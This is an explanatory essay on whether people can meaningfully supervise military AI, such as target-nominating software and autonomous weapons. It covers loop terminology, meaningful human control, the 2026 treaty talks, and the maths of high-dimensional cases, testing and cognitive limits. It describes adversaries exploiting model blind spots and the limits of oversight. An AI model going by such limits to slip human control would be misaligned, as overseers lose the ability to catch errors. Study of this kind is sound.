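# Human supervision of machine decisions in high-dimensional military operations

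## What supervision means and why complexity might defeat it

Human supervision of military machines means giving a person the power to approve, correct or stop what a machine recommends or does. Armed forces apply it to software that sorts intelligence, ranks targets and plans movements, and to weapons that find their own targets. Official policy relies heavily on it because the law of war places duties on states and people, not machines. Supervision is difficult because the software may weigh thousands of variables at once, while the person responsible for the result may have only a screen, a few minutes and an ordinary memory.

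### Approving and interrupting

The machines fall into two broad classes. A decision-support system recommends targets, plans or classifications, and a person accepts or rejects them. An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. Both classes already exist. According to a Reuters report that bdnews24 (2026) carried in March, forces have used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf.

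Military writers sort these arrangements by the person's position relative to the "loop" of machine decisions. Wood (2026), who works on the ethics of autonomous systems at Hamburg University of Technology, explains that a human in the loop usually means a person who takes a direct part in each decision. With a human on the loop, the machine carries out its mission without pausing for a person to act, but a person can override it at any time. With a human off the loop, nobody can guide or override the machine after launch.

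The first two differ in practice when the overseer does nothing. A machine that needs approval for each action stops if the overseer is distracted, overloaded or unsure, whereas one that the overseer can only interrupt goes ahead with the strike. Neither position guarantees control. Wood points out that an operator may have to press a button before every weapon release and still not understand the machine and the surroundings well enough for that step to be useful.

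### Three things to supervise

A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. A supply officer must send a convoy down one of two roads, and a program recommends one of them. It describes each road by four numbers:

| | North road | South road |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time (hours) | 3 | 5 |
| Attacks expected this week | 2 | 0 |
| Houses close to the road | 10 | 200 |
| Load the weakest bridge can bear (tonnes) | 60 | 50 |

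Each row is a feature, a variable that describes the case. The dimension of the problem is the number of separate variables needed to describe it, here four. To rank the roads, the program also needs an objective, which consists of the goals, weights and constraints that turn the numbers into a preference. Building machines around an objective that people supply is so common that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call it the standard model of the field in their textbook on artificial intelligence.

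Suppose this program minimises travel hours plus twice the number of expected attacks, and considers only roads whose bridges can bear 40 tonnes. Both roads meet that requirement. The north road takes 3 hours with 2 expected attacks, so it scores 3 + 2 × 2 = 7. The south road takes 5 hours with no expected attacks, so it scores 5 + 2 × 0 = 5, and the program recommends it. This recommendation depends on the weight given to attacks, and the program would recommend the north road if each expected attack counted as less than one hour of travel.

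The program gives the houses no weight. If the officer wants to keep fighting away from villages, the program is using a proxy objective, which stands in for what people want but leaves some of it out. Adding a penalty of 0.05 for each house raises the north road's total to 7.5 and the south road's to 15, which reverses the recommendation. The example also shows the difference between dimension and effective dimension, which is the number of variables that affect the decision. The program's effective dimension is two, because both bridges are strong enough and the houses have no weight. For an officer who cares about the villagers, it is three, because the number of houses also matters.

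The officer could supervise any of three things here. One is the single recommendation, "take the south road". People err both by following a machine's advice when it is wrong (automation bias) and by rejecting it when it is right (algorithm aversion).

Another is the model that produced the forecast of attacks. It may draw on drone images and thousands of patrol reports, so its input can have far more dimensions than the four numbers on the officer's screen. The "0" in the attacks row doesn't show whether the model's training records included any road like this one. Finding that out requires testing the model on many cases, well before the convoy is waiting.

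The officer could also examine the objective and ask why it values an attack at two hours and a house at nothing. Success in one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success in the others. Even with a perfect forecast, the machine will still send the lorries through the village if its objective gives houses no value.

### What effective oversight requires

Supervision is meaningful when the overseer has the information, understanding, time and authority to catch errors and change the outcome. Research on civilian systems points to much the same conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It measures effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the frequency and severity of harm, so a formal sign-off alone does not show that oversight is effective. According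 to the paper, overseers can intervene only if they have both the understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough causal influence to take it. Whether they have these depends on their training and motivation, the interface and its explanations, and the time and clear responsibilities their organisation provides.

Gaube and colleagues also rank three things oversight can achieve by difficulty. The easiest is for a person to take over when the machine fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is detecting errors, which depends on whether the errors are visible, whether the particular overseer can spot them, and whether any available intervention would work. The hardest is what the group calls synergy, where the overseer overrides the machine when it is wrong, trusts it when it is right, and person and machine together do better than either alone.

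One person does not have to do all the supervising. The same framework divides oversight into a real-time layer, in which supervisors halt or correct single outputs, a systemic layer, in which developers study results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, and a compliance layer, which enforces rules and contracts. The officer's decision to approve or reject the south road is real-time oversight, while testing the attack forecast or giving the houses a weight is systemic. Gaube and colleagues rate the illusion of control as the most critical danger. It arises when an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

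### Meaningful human control and its critics

In the debate about weapons, the demand for more than nominal supervision is known as "meaningful human control". Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase in 2013 while calling on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. The group is named after the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Moyes wanted states to define "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The words "individual attacks" set a high standard because they require control over each attack, which rules out a general authorisation given in advance. The group gave little detail about what such control would consist of.

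Five years later the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven observed that policymakers and engineers still had no detailed theory of the idea, and proposed one. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will, which argued that a person controls an action when the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

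A weapon could in principle meet both conditions with nobody watching it, and could fail both even if a bored operator approved every shot. Complexity makes both conditions harder to meet, because tracking requires the machine to respond to everything that matters morally, and tracing requires somebody to understand the machine.

Wood thinks some versions of the requirement for human control are too strict. If control means that a person must take part or watch while the machine works, the requirement amounts to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Wood argues that people can instead establish control beforehand, by setting the parameters of use, restricting the deployment and tying each launch to a definite human decision. A machine used in this way extends the will of the person who launches it, and Wood distinguishes such systems from those onto which people offload their will.

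Wood gives the example of a thermostat that reads its owner's body temperature and learns to keep the office feeling like 72°F to that person. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers. The thermostat failed to track a moral reason its owner had. Wood argues that it was still under the owner's control throughout, even if the owner could adjust it only in the early morning. The owner failed by forgetting about the colleague.

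This is persuasive in the thermostat example, where the colleague's health is a single missing variable that a more attentive owner would have remembered. It is less clearly persuasive when the missing variable is one of several hundred and no amount of attention would have brought it to mind. Control in advance helps by letting the commander work through the situation earlier and more calmly, but the commander still has to foresee what effects the parameters will have. Wood also assumes throughout that states and manufacturers act in good faith.

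### The official wording in December 2026

American policy uses the term "judgement" where Article 36 used "control". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each strike. It does require that the system be readily understandable to trained operators, and that they have transparent feedback on its status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The underlying definitions came into dispute as the Pentagon pushed AI into more weapons. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update of the existing terms.

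The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one state can block a text. Its expert group had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was probably because some states found the older phrase too political. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report containing the elements of a possible instrument. States in the group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a set of weapons and other technology, "operating together", that can find, choose and attack a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

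On a plain reading, a tool that only proposes targets for a person to approve lies outside this description, but the boundary is unclear. Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts spoke of "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that merely helps, such as a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The new wording may include such equipment. In a network of sensors, analysis software and launchers, the part that spots a target and the part that confirms it can change from one engagement to the next. An overseer needs to know which combination makes up the weapon, but it is not always possible to determine this beforehand.

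States also changed the passages on human control before they adopted the report. The International Committee of the Red Cross commented on the July draft in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which describes one paragraph requiring "human judgement and control" and specific measures to implement it, and another requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. States changed the first phrase to "control and human judgment", so "human" no longer clearly modifies "control". According to a UN transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. According to another, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's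 use.

Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relayed an account from anonymous sources that American and Russian diplomats spent the last 15 hours of the talks revising the text and struck out language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation. If this second-hand account is accurate, the states removed the requirement for predictability, one of the properties that would let a person supervise a machine without following its every step.

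At the treaty's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, but failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Løvold (2026), writing for a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the final night of drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Russia and the United States hold that existing law suffices. As of December 2026, no treaty specifies how much human control an autonomous weapon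 requires, and the most detailed wording that states have agreed on is a set of elements for an instrument they have yet to write.

### The argument from complexity

All of this wording presumes that a suitably placed person can do the job. The argument from complexity denies it, and it is short enough to set out in full:

1. The situations in which armed forces use these machines involve more variables than a person can comprehend.
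2. A person supervises a decision meaningfully only by comprehending the variables on which it rests.
3. So human supervision of these machines is nominal: somebody holds the title and presses the button, but cannot catch the errors that the arrangement exists to catch.

The second premise has some official support. The Pentagon's insistence on systems that operators can readily understand makes sense only if understanding matters, and Gaube and colleagues make it a condition of any useful intervention. But "comprehend" must mean the same thing in both premises, or the conclusion does not follow. If it means holding every variable in mind at once, the first premise is plausible but the second seems too strict. If it means knowing enough to notice a serious mistake, the second premise is nearly obvious but the first becomes a claim that needs testing. The argument also applies differently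 depending on what the overseer supervises. An officer might be unable to follow a model with ten thousand inputs but still see that an objective gives no weight to houses.

The first of three replies is that few variables matter. A situation may take thousands of numbers to describe while the decision depends on only five. The effective dimension is then small enough for a human to handle, and premise 1 fails for the variables that matter.

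One can also reject premise 2 by arguing that supervision does not require understanding every variable. A commander might rely on test results, warning signs or colleagues who each understand a part. Wood's defence of control in advance and the case for dividing oversight into layers are versions of this argument.

The remaining reply accepts both premises for the current situation but proposes to change that situation by reducing its complexity. Complexity reduction covers any step that lowers the number of variables or cases to supervise, whether by discarding features, summarising them, or limiting where, when and against what a machine may act. The convoy program had already done some of this before the officer saw the screen, when it reduced thousands of patrol reports to a single figure for expected attacks.

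## Theory: how possible situations outnumber human reviews

The argument from complexity starts from the claim that possible situations far outnumber the ones people can review. In an invented example, a program nominates buildings for air strikes, and an officer approves or rejects each nomination. Every nomination consists of 30 yes/no facts, such as whether a wanted man's phone connected nearby in the last hour, whether a school stands within 300 metres, and whether the newest photograph is less than six hours old. Each fact doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 facts allow 2^30, or 1,073,741,824. An officer who tried to decide the right answer to all of them in advance, at one minute each and without sleeping, would need about 2,040 years.

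| Yes/no facts | Possible cases | Time to review them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 2,040 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 2.1 million years |

Extra staff are of limited help. Ten thousand officers could review the 30-fact list in about 75 days, but ten more facts would extend the work to two centuries. Many combinations are impossible, such as a person standing on the third floor of a collapsed building, but excluding 999 of every 1,000 combinations only offsets the effect of about ten facts.

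### Bellman's curse

The mathematician Richard Bellman named this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality in 1957. He studied decisions made in sequence, such as how much stock a military depot should order each month. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) had traced the difficulty to the obvious way of planning, which is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out the result of each and pick the best. Ten decisions with four options each give 4^10 sequences, about a million.

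In Bellman's view this "price of excessive dimensionality" came from "a demand for too much information". A planner doesn't need the whole sequence, only a rule that gives the best decision for whatever state the system is in now. Write f_N(p) for the best result obtainable from state p with N decisions left, and T_k(p) for the state that option k leads to. Then

f_N(p) = the largest value, over all options k, of f_(N−1)(T_k(p)).

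The planner solves the problem for one remaining decision, uses that answer to solve it for two, and works back to the start. If the depot can be in 50 states, ten decisions with four options each take 10 × 50 × 4 = 2,000 calculations, so the planner doesn't have to check all of the about one million sequences.

The weak point is the number of states, because the calculation has to cover all of them and they multiply with each variable added to the description. Fifty states are easy to cover, but describing each state with 30 yes/no facts gives about 1.07 billion possible states. Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality.

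An overseer can examine the rule by which the machine decides instead of judging each decision as it comes, much as Bellman's method looks for a rule for making decisions. This is the kind of advance control that Wood defends, but it requires someone to check a rule that applies to a billion cases.

### Why a new case rarely resembles an old one

People review some cases rather than every case, and judge new ones by their similarity to those they have reviewed. This works well when there are few variables but badly when there are many.

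Suppose the officer has carefully reviewed 10,000 nominations and counts a new one as familiar if it differs from a reviewed one in at most three of the 30 facts. Each reviewed nomination makes 4,526 cases familiar: itself, 30 that differ in one fact, 435 that differ in two and 4,060 that differ in three. The 10,000 reviews therefore cover at most about 45 million cases, or 4% of the total. Every other case differs from every reviewed one in at least four facts, and the school may be one of them.

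Something similar happens with quantities that vary continuously. Put each variable on a scale from 0 to 1, so that two variables make a square, three make a cube, and d variables make a "unit cube" of d dimensions. Call a case extreme on a variable if it lies within 0.05 of either end of the scale. The middle stretch has length 0.9, so the share of the cube that is in the middle on every variable is 0.9^d, and the share that is extreme on at least one is 1 − 0.9^d. That comes to 19% for two variables, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. With fifty variables, then, a case that is ordinary in every respect is a rarity. A standing order to "refer unusual cases to a human" would refer nearly all of them, if a case counts as unusual when any one variable is extreme. (The calculation spreads the cases evenly through the cube, which real cases seldom do.)

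Similarity between cases also becomes less informative. Two nominations drawn at random from the 1.07 billion disagree on 15 facts on average, and about 96% of such pairs disagree on between 10 and 20. Most past cases are therefore about equally unlike the new one. *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, a 1999 paper by Beyer, Goldstein and two other computer scientists, proves a general version of this. If the spread of distances shrinks relative to the average distance as variables are added, the distance from a new point to the farthest stored point approaches the distance to the nearest one.

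The theorem concerns the limit as the number of variables grows, so the group also ran simulations with a million stored points to see how quickly the effect appears. With one variable, the farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest, but with twenty it was only about four times as far. The effect did not require independent variables, since the results were almost the same in one set of data where each variable depended partly on the one before.

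### When few variables matter

The same paper gives the best reason to doubt that any of this applies to a real decision. Beyer and colleagues generated points with up to 100 coordinates, calculating each point's coordinates from two underlying numbers. Distances between these points behaved as they do in one or two dimensions, however many coordinates the points had. Military data often contain this kind of redundancy, as when ten sensors track one lorry and produce ten streams of numbers describing a single position.

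A low effective dimension shrinks the officer's task just as much. If only five of the 30 facts bear on whether a strike is lawful and useful, the officer has 32 combinations to think through, which takes about half an hour.

But somebody has to know which five of the 30 facts to keep, out of 142,506 possible choices, and the right choice may depend on the case. Any method for discarding variables also has to account for facts that rarely matter but are decisive when they do. For example, the answer to whether the building is a hospital would be "no" for almost every nomination, so a statistical search for influential variables could easily rank that fact near the bottom, even though a "yes" should usually decide the case.

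Beyer and colleagues describe another exception. Comparison with past cases remains meaningful if the data form tight clusters and the new case is certain to fall inside one, as might be true of a supply depot's routine traffic. The comparison is no longer guaranteed to be meaningful once a new case can fall outside every cluster, and an enemy who practises deception is trying to produce such cases.

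### What random sampling can show

An overseer can put an upper limit on a machine's error rate without understanding the space of possible cases. Suppose the machine errs with some fixed probability p, and the overseer checks n of its decisions, drawn at random. The chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)^n, which is about 0.05 for p = 1/10,000 and n = 30,000. So if the overseer checks 30,000 random decisions and all are right, the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, meaning that a machine with a higher rate would pass such a test less than one time in twenty.

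The formula doesn't include the number of variables, so the same 30,000 checks are enough for a machine with four inputs or ten thousand. At a minute each, they take 500 hours, about three months' work for one person. This seriously weakens the argument's second premise, because an inspector who understands one case at a time can still learn a fact about the whole set of cases.

The inspector must also be able to recognise errors. One who overlooks half of them needs 60,000 clean checks to reach the same conclusion. Even for an inspector who overlooks none, finding a single error raises the requirement to about 47,000 checks with no other errors. Each retraining in effect produces a new model, so the count starts again.

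A machine with a low overall error rate can also fail on every case of a rare type. Suppose one nomination in 20,000 concerns a hospital, and the machine gets all of these wrong and no others. Its error rate is 1 in 20,000, well within the limit. A test of 30,000 random nominations would include 1.5 hospital nominations on average, and there is about a 22% chance that it would include none, in which case the machine would pass with no errors.

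The largest weakness is that the result holds only for conditions like those in the sample. Learned models, which get their rules from examples instead of from a programmer, have the same weakness. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, explain that developers measure a model's accuracy on data held back from training and then assume that future cases will resemble those data. Where the model had few training examples, it still produces an answer, but that answer can be far from the truth.

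In war, the enemy has a reason to make future cases different from past ones. An opponent who discovers that the machine always misjudges hospitals, or mistakes a certain tarpaulin for a missile launcher, can make that rare case common. If it rises from one nomination in 20,000 to one in ten, the error rate also rises to one in ten, although the machine has not changed. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, expected the search for such weaknesses to become a permanent part of military strategy. They were especially worried about weapons built on publicly available models, because an enemy can download the same model and search it for weaknesses at leisure.

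The facts themselves may also come from a model. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection system that judges 95% of single images correctly but needs up to 30 images to judge one large object. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error per object is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. By the same calculation, if software fills in each of the 30 facts in the strike nomination with 95% accuracy, nearly four in five nominations will contain a false fact. For 95% of nominations to be free of error, the software would have to be about 99.8% accurate on each fact.

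### Testing combinations instead of cases

Random samples tend to miss rare cases, but engineers have a way to look for them. Between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied what triggers failures in ordinary software. They found that one or two input variables cause most failures, and that failures become progressively rarer as more variables are involved (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016, *Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability*). NIST calls this the interaction rule, and by 2016 it had seen no failure that involved more than six variables (NIST, 2016).

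If two variables are enough to trigger a fault, testers need to try every combination of values for every pair of variables, but they needn't try every complete case. One test covers many pairs at once. With three yes/no facts there are eight cases, but four tests are enough:

| | Fact A | Fact B | Fact C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | no | no | no |
| Test 2 | yes | yes | no |
| Test 3 | yes | no | yes |
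| Test 4 | no | yes | yes |

Whichever two columns one picks, all four combinations (no-no, yes-yes, yes-no and no-yes) appear somewhere.

The reduction in tests grows quickly as facts are added. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair. It is the smallest n for which the number of ways to choose n/2 items (rounded up) from n − 1 is at least the number of facts. There are 15 ways for n = 7 and 35 for n = 8, so 20 facts need 8 tests, compared with 1,048,576 complete cases. Thirty facts also need 8 tests, and a thousand would need 14.

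Eight tests are enough to show every pair of facts in all four combinations of "yes" and "no". In the first test, every answer is "no". Over the other seven, each fact gets "yes" exactly four times, and no two facts get it in the same four tests. Any two groups of four tests out of seven overlap, so at least one test has "yes" for both facts. Because the two groups are different but the same size, each fact also has a test where it alone is "yes". The first test has "no" for both.

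Covering larger combinations takes more tests, but the totals are still small. For 16 yes/no facts, Lawrence and colleagues list a set of 179 tests that covers every combination of values for any six of them. Complete testing would take 65,536 tests. NIST reports that Lockheed Martin used the method in eight pilot projects on aerospace software, saving 20% of its testing costs and increasing test coverage by 20% to 50%.

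This seems to avoid the curse of dimensionality, but only if the interaction rule holds. The rule holds for conventional software because programmers write explicit conditions, such as "if the altitude is below 100 metres and the radar is off", that seldom involve more than a few variables. Nobody writes such conditions into a learned model. Stadelmann and colleagues describe training as fitting a continuous function to the examples, and the output can depend on all the inputs together. Feldman and colleagues cite experiments in which image classifiers failed on pictures only slightly different from ones they had classified correctly.

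Pairwise tests could miss such a fault, as an extreme example shows. Suppose a model counts incriminating facts and goes wrong only when at least 25 of the 30 are "yes", because its training data contained no such cases. None of the eight tests described above has more than 20 "yes" answers, so the model passes them all. NIST's counts of software failures are not evidence that learned models lack faults like this.

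The method of choosing test conditions does carry over. Testers can treat night, snow, smoke, camera angle and other factors as 20 yes/no conditions, choose eight combinations that cover all the pairs, and collect about 300 random images under each combination. If the model gets all 2,400 right, testers can be 95% confident, for each combination, that its error rate there is below 1%. The test data are guaranteed to include snow at night. But the test doesn't prove that the model will cope with snow at night through smoke, unless one of the eight combinations happens to include all three. Testers also have to think of smoke before they can include it as a condition.

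### Ashby's law

In the 1950s, W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control systems), set out the most general form of the argument from complexity as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" here means the number of different states something can take. According to the law, a controller can keep an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to match the disturbances that would upset it. This argument doesn't depend on learned models or on how many things a person can keep in mind.

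The simplest version of the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes whenever the controller gives them the same response. A controller that faces 12 disturbances with three responses must use at least one response for four or more disturbances, which by assumption produce at least four different outcomes. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. The officer faces 2^30 possible nominations with two buttons, approve and reject, which leaves at least 2^29, or about 537 million, outcomes. More skill or time would not lower this minimum, because it depends only on the number of nominations and the number of buttons.

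Most differences between outcomes don't matter, so only the disturbances that change an important outcome need a matching response. A fuse has only two states, but it protects a house against many different faults in the wiring and appliances. This works because the faults it exists to stop all cause too much current, and it doesn't need to distinguish between harmless states. Similarly, the officer only needs to separate acceptable strikes from unacceptable ones, not steer among 537 million outcomes, and two buttons are enough for that.

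The assumption behind the division also fails for a veto, because rejecting any nomination has the same immediate outcome, no strike. An officer who rejects everything will never approve an unlawful attack, but will also never approve a strike on a real missile launcher. A crew under missile attack can't safely reject everything, because refusing to fire also causes casualties.

Ashby's law does not rule out supervision, but it implies that the supervisor needs a dependable sign of danger. Current gives the fuse such a sign, and an officer with two buttons needs one that is just as dependable. One candidate is a measure of the model's own uncertainty, which could warn the officer of unfamiliar inputs. Stadelmann and colleagues note that several such measures exist, but that they often require heavy computation and special expertise, that existing commercial systems often lack them, and that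 models can still be confidently wrong. Ashby's law does not determine whether all the serious errors in a given military task share a sign that could be shown on a screen, so this has to be established for each task.

### The size of real command problems

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US Air Force, tried to measure how hard real command tasks are. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) rated ten games and ten military tasks on ten characteristics, from 0 (absent) to 4 (present to a large extent). One task was managing the radar aboard an airborne warning aircraft, whose crew must detect, track and identify everything flying nearby.

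| Characteristic | Chess | Airborne radar |
|---|---|---|
| Problem complexity | 2 | 2 |
| Difficulty of dividing it into parts | 3 | 2 |
| Change in the environment | 0 | 3 |
| Clutter and noise | 0 | 3 |
| Missing information | 0 | 2 |
| Operational risks and benefits | 0 | 3 |

Chess has about 10^50 reachable positions, but it gets the same complexity score as the radar task. The radar task differs from chess because the weather, the enemy and the rules of engagement keep changing, an adversary jams and hides, and mistakes can kill people and destroy aircraft. The ratings are rough, since Walsh and colleagues relied on one service member for each military task. Still, they suggest that the number of possible cases is a poor guide to how hard a task is to supervise. One can generate as many representative chess games as one likes, but simulating the enemy's countermeasures in the radar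 task is much harder, so the 30,000 representative cases that sampling requires may not exist.

Air planning shows how quickly the number of possibilities grows. The master air attack plan sets out which air missions will take place, and when, over a given period. Preparing the orders to carry it out takes several days. In a much simplified version, a planner assigns one of ten available groups of aircraft to each of 50 missions, which allows 10^50 plans, as many as there are positions in chess. The RAND team tested two standard planning methods on this kind of problem, one that searches systematically for the best plan and one that builds a plan by taking the best-looking step each time.

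The program searches the 10^50 possible plans, and the commander reads only one, perhaps 50 lines long. The commander can check that this plan sends no tanker into range of enemy missiles and leaves no bomber short of fuel, but can't tell from reading it whether a much better plan was available.

Dividing a problem into parts reduces the number of cases just as sharply. If the 30 facts fall into three groups of ten that don't affect one another, the officer can review each group separately, which means 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 cases, or about 51 hours. According to the ratings, the radar task is somewhat easier to divide than chess, because choosing radar modes, reading the returns and identifying aircraft are partly separate jobs. The links between these jobs are dangerous because an error in reading the returns becomes an error in identification.

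A chain of command already does some of this dividing. Feldman and colleagues observe that orders and procedures come before a soldier's first shot and reduce the dimensionality of the decision. If orders settle 15 of the 30 facts before the nomination arrives, 32,768 cases remain. Feldman and colleagues nevertheless predict that armed forces will eventually have to remove people from combat decisions, as "speed and dimensionality become incomprehensible", even to people with machine assistance. They reason that a machine can carry out a high-level decision almost at once, without the intermediate judgements that would have narrowed the problem. This forecast about how armed forces will organise themselves doesn't follow from the mathematics. A force could keep the intermediate steps and accept the delay, though an enemy who dropped them would act faster.

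### Plans too clever to follow

Another version of the argument concerns machine output that is right for reasons nobody can see. Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an officer at the army's cyber command, make it in *Alien Oracles* (2025). They claim that the more creative and less obvious a machine's strategic judgement is, the harder it is for commanders to understand at once. Their explanation is that such systems find solutions by exploring on their own and optimise only for performance, so they don't need to follow the principles and historical analogies that officers learn.

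Their main evidence comes from games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and experts at first thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake. Another program won at the video game StarCraft II with strategies that leading players found bizarre. These cases show that a strong move can look like a bad one, but they don't establish a general relation between creativity and comprehensibility. Establishing one would require measuring both across many plans, including creative plans that failed.

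The claim also treats two kinds of understanding as one. A commander may understand what a plan does without seeing why it is the best available. In Hill and Blair's own historical example, Ulysses S. Grant proposed in 1863 to cut his army loose from its supply lines and attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate, William Tecumseh Sherman, understood the plan well enough to predict disaster. The plan worked, so Sherman had misjudged its chances of success, not misunderstood what it involved. A commander who understands a machine's plan to that extent can still ask whom it endangers and whether it is lawful, even without seeing why it is the best option.

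Judging the chances is harder, and here Hill and Blair have a point. They propose that commanders base their trust on results and on agreement between independently developed systems, rather than on explanations, which may be plausible without matching what the system computed. But a record of results is a sample, and it supports conclusions only about similar cases. A machine might earn a commander's trust with a thousand ordinary plans and then propose a plan like Vicksburg. The earlier plans would be little evidence of whether the new one would work, because being unlike them is what makes it creative.

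## Laboratory studies of how many variables people can weigh

The argument from complexity depends both on how many cases are possible and on how many variables one person can take into account. Psychologists have measured the latter in several ways. People seem to reach a limit at about four variables when they must combine them all at once, but they can work through a longer list one item at a time.

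### Four variables at once

In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues asked 30 people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions. Variables interact when the effect of one depends on another. For example, if rain adds one hour to a convoy's journey on tarmac but three hours on a dirt road, rain and surface interact, and the size of the interaction is 3 − 1 = 2 hours. If that difference is two hours for loaded lorries but half an hour for empty ones, three variables interact. Describing this takes eight journey times, one for each combination of weather, surface and load. Four variables need 16 figures and five need 32.

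The participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with such data. Each problem paired graphs of invented data with an unfinished sentence, which the participant had to complete to match the graphs. People usually make a hard problem manageable by chunking, or merging several items into one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news release about the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step. The team chose this task because chunking is little help with an interaction, which requires the reader to consider all the variables together.

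Accuracy and speed fell significantly when the number of variables rose from three to four. With five, the participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are the limit of human processing capacity. The participants' experience strengthens this result, since people new to such graphs would presumably do worse. But 30 people is a small sample, and the experiment used only one kind of problem.

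Later experiments with similar material have not settled whether the limit is four variables. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, a 2022 study, gave 86 students interaction graphs but used no more than four variables. Ali and Peebles (2018), in *The effect of graphical format and instruction*, tested 76 psychology students on three-variable graphs and found that those shown bar graphs did better than those shown line graphs. Training also affected performance. Results on such tests therefore depend on the display and the reader's practice as well as on mental capacity.

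Research on memory gives a similar number. Cowan, in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts the capacity of working memory's central store at three to five meaningful items in young adults. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a dispute over this figure. The psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone argued that Cowan had counted remembered facts but not the mental effort of applying procedures to them, and that a full count would come closer to seven. Cowan replied that the tasks behind the higher figure gave people time to rehearse items and group them into chunks. Both numbers are far below the 30 facts in the strike nomination.

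However, this limit applies only to variables that a person has to combine. The convoy program's score is a sum, so an officer can check it one term at a time, however many terms it has. A nearby school, for example, is a reason for caution whatever the other 29 facts are. The limit matters when the meaning of one fact depends on several others. A two-day-old photograph may be good enough for a bunker but not for a house. It is worse still if displaced families have been moving into the district, and worse again at night, when they would be indoors, so judging the photograph already involves four variables.

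The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned that an overloaded worker may "revert to a simplified version of the task" and therefore make the wrong decision. It expected the problem to be worst under time pressure and in unusual combinations of circumstances.

### More information and more confidence

Halford's participants could tell when they were doing badly, because their confidence fell along with their accuracy, but experts working on a familiar subject may not notice. *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy* (Slovic, 1973) reports a study of eight expert handicappers, people who predict horse races from records of past form. Each chose the five most useful variables from a list of 88, which included the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and then chose the best 10, 20 and 40.

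According to the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter for intelligence analysts, the handicappers then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, without knowing which races they were. They judged each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

With five variables, participants picked the winner in 17% of races and expected to be right in 19%, according to *Additional information*, a textbook chapter on the research. The chapter adds that each race had ten horses, so guessing would have been right 10% of the time. Accuracy was still 17% with ten variables and with 40, but confidence rose to 24% with ten and to above 30% with 40.

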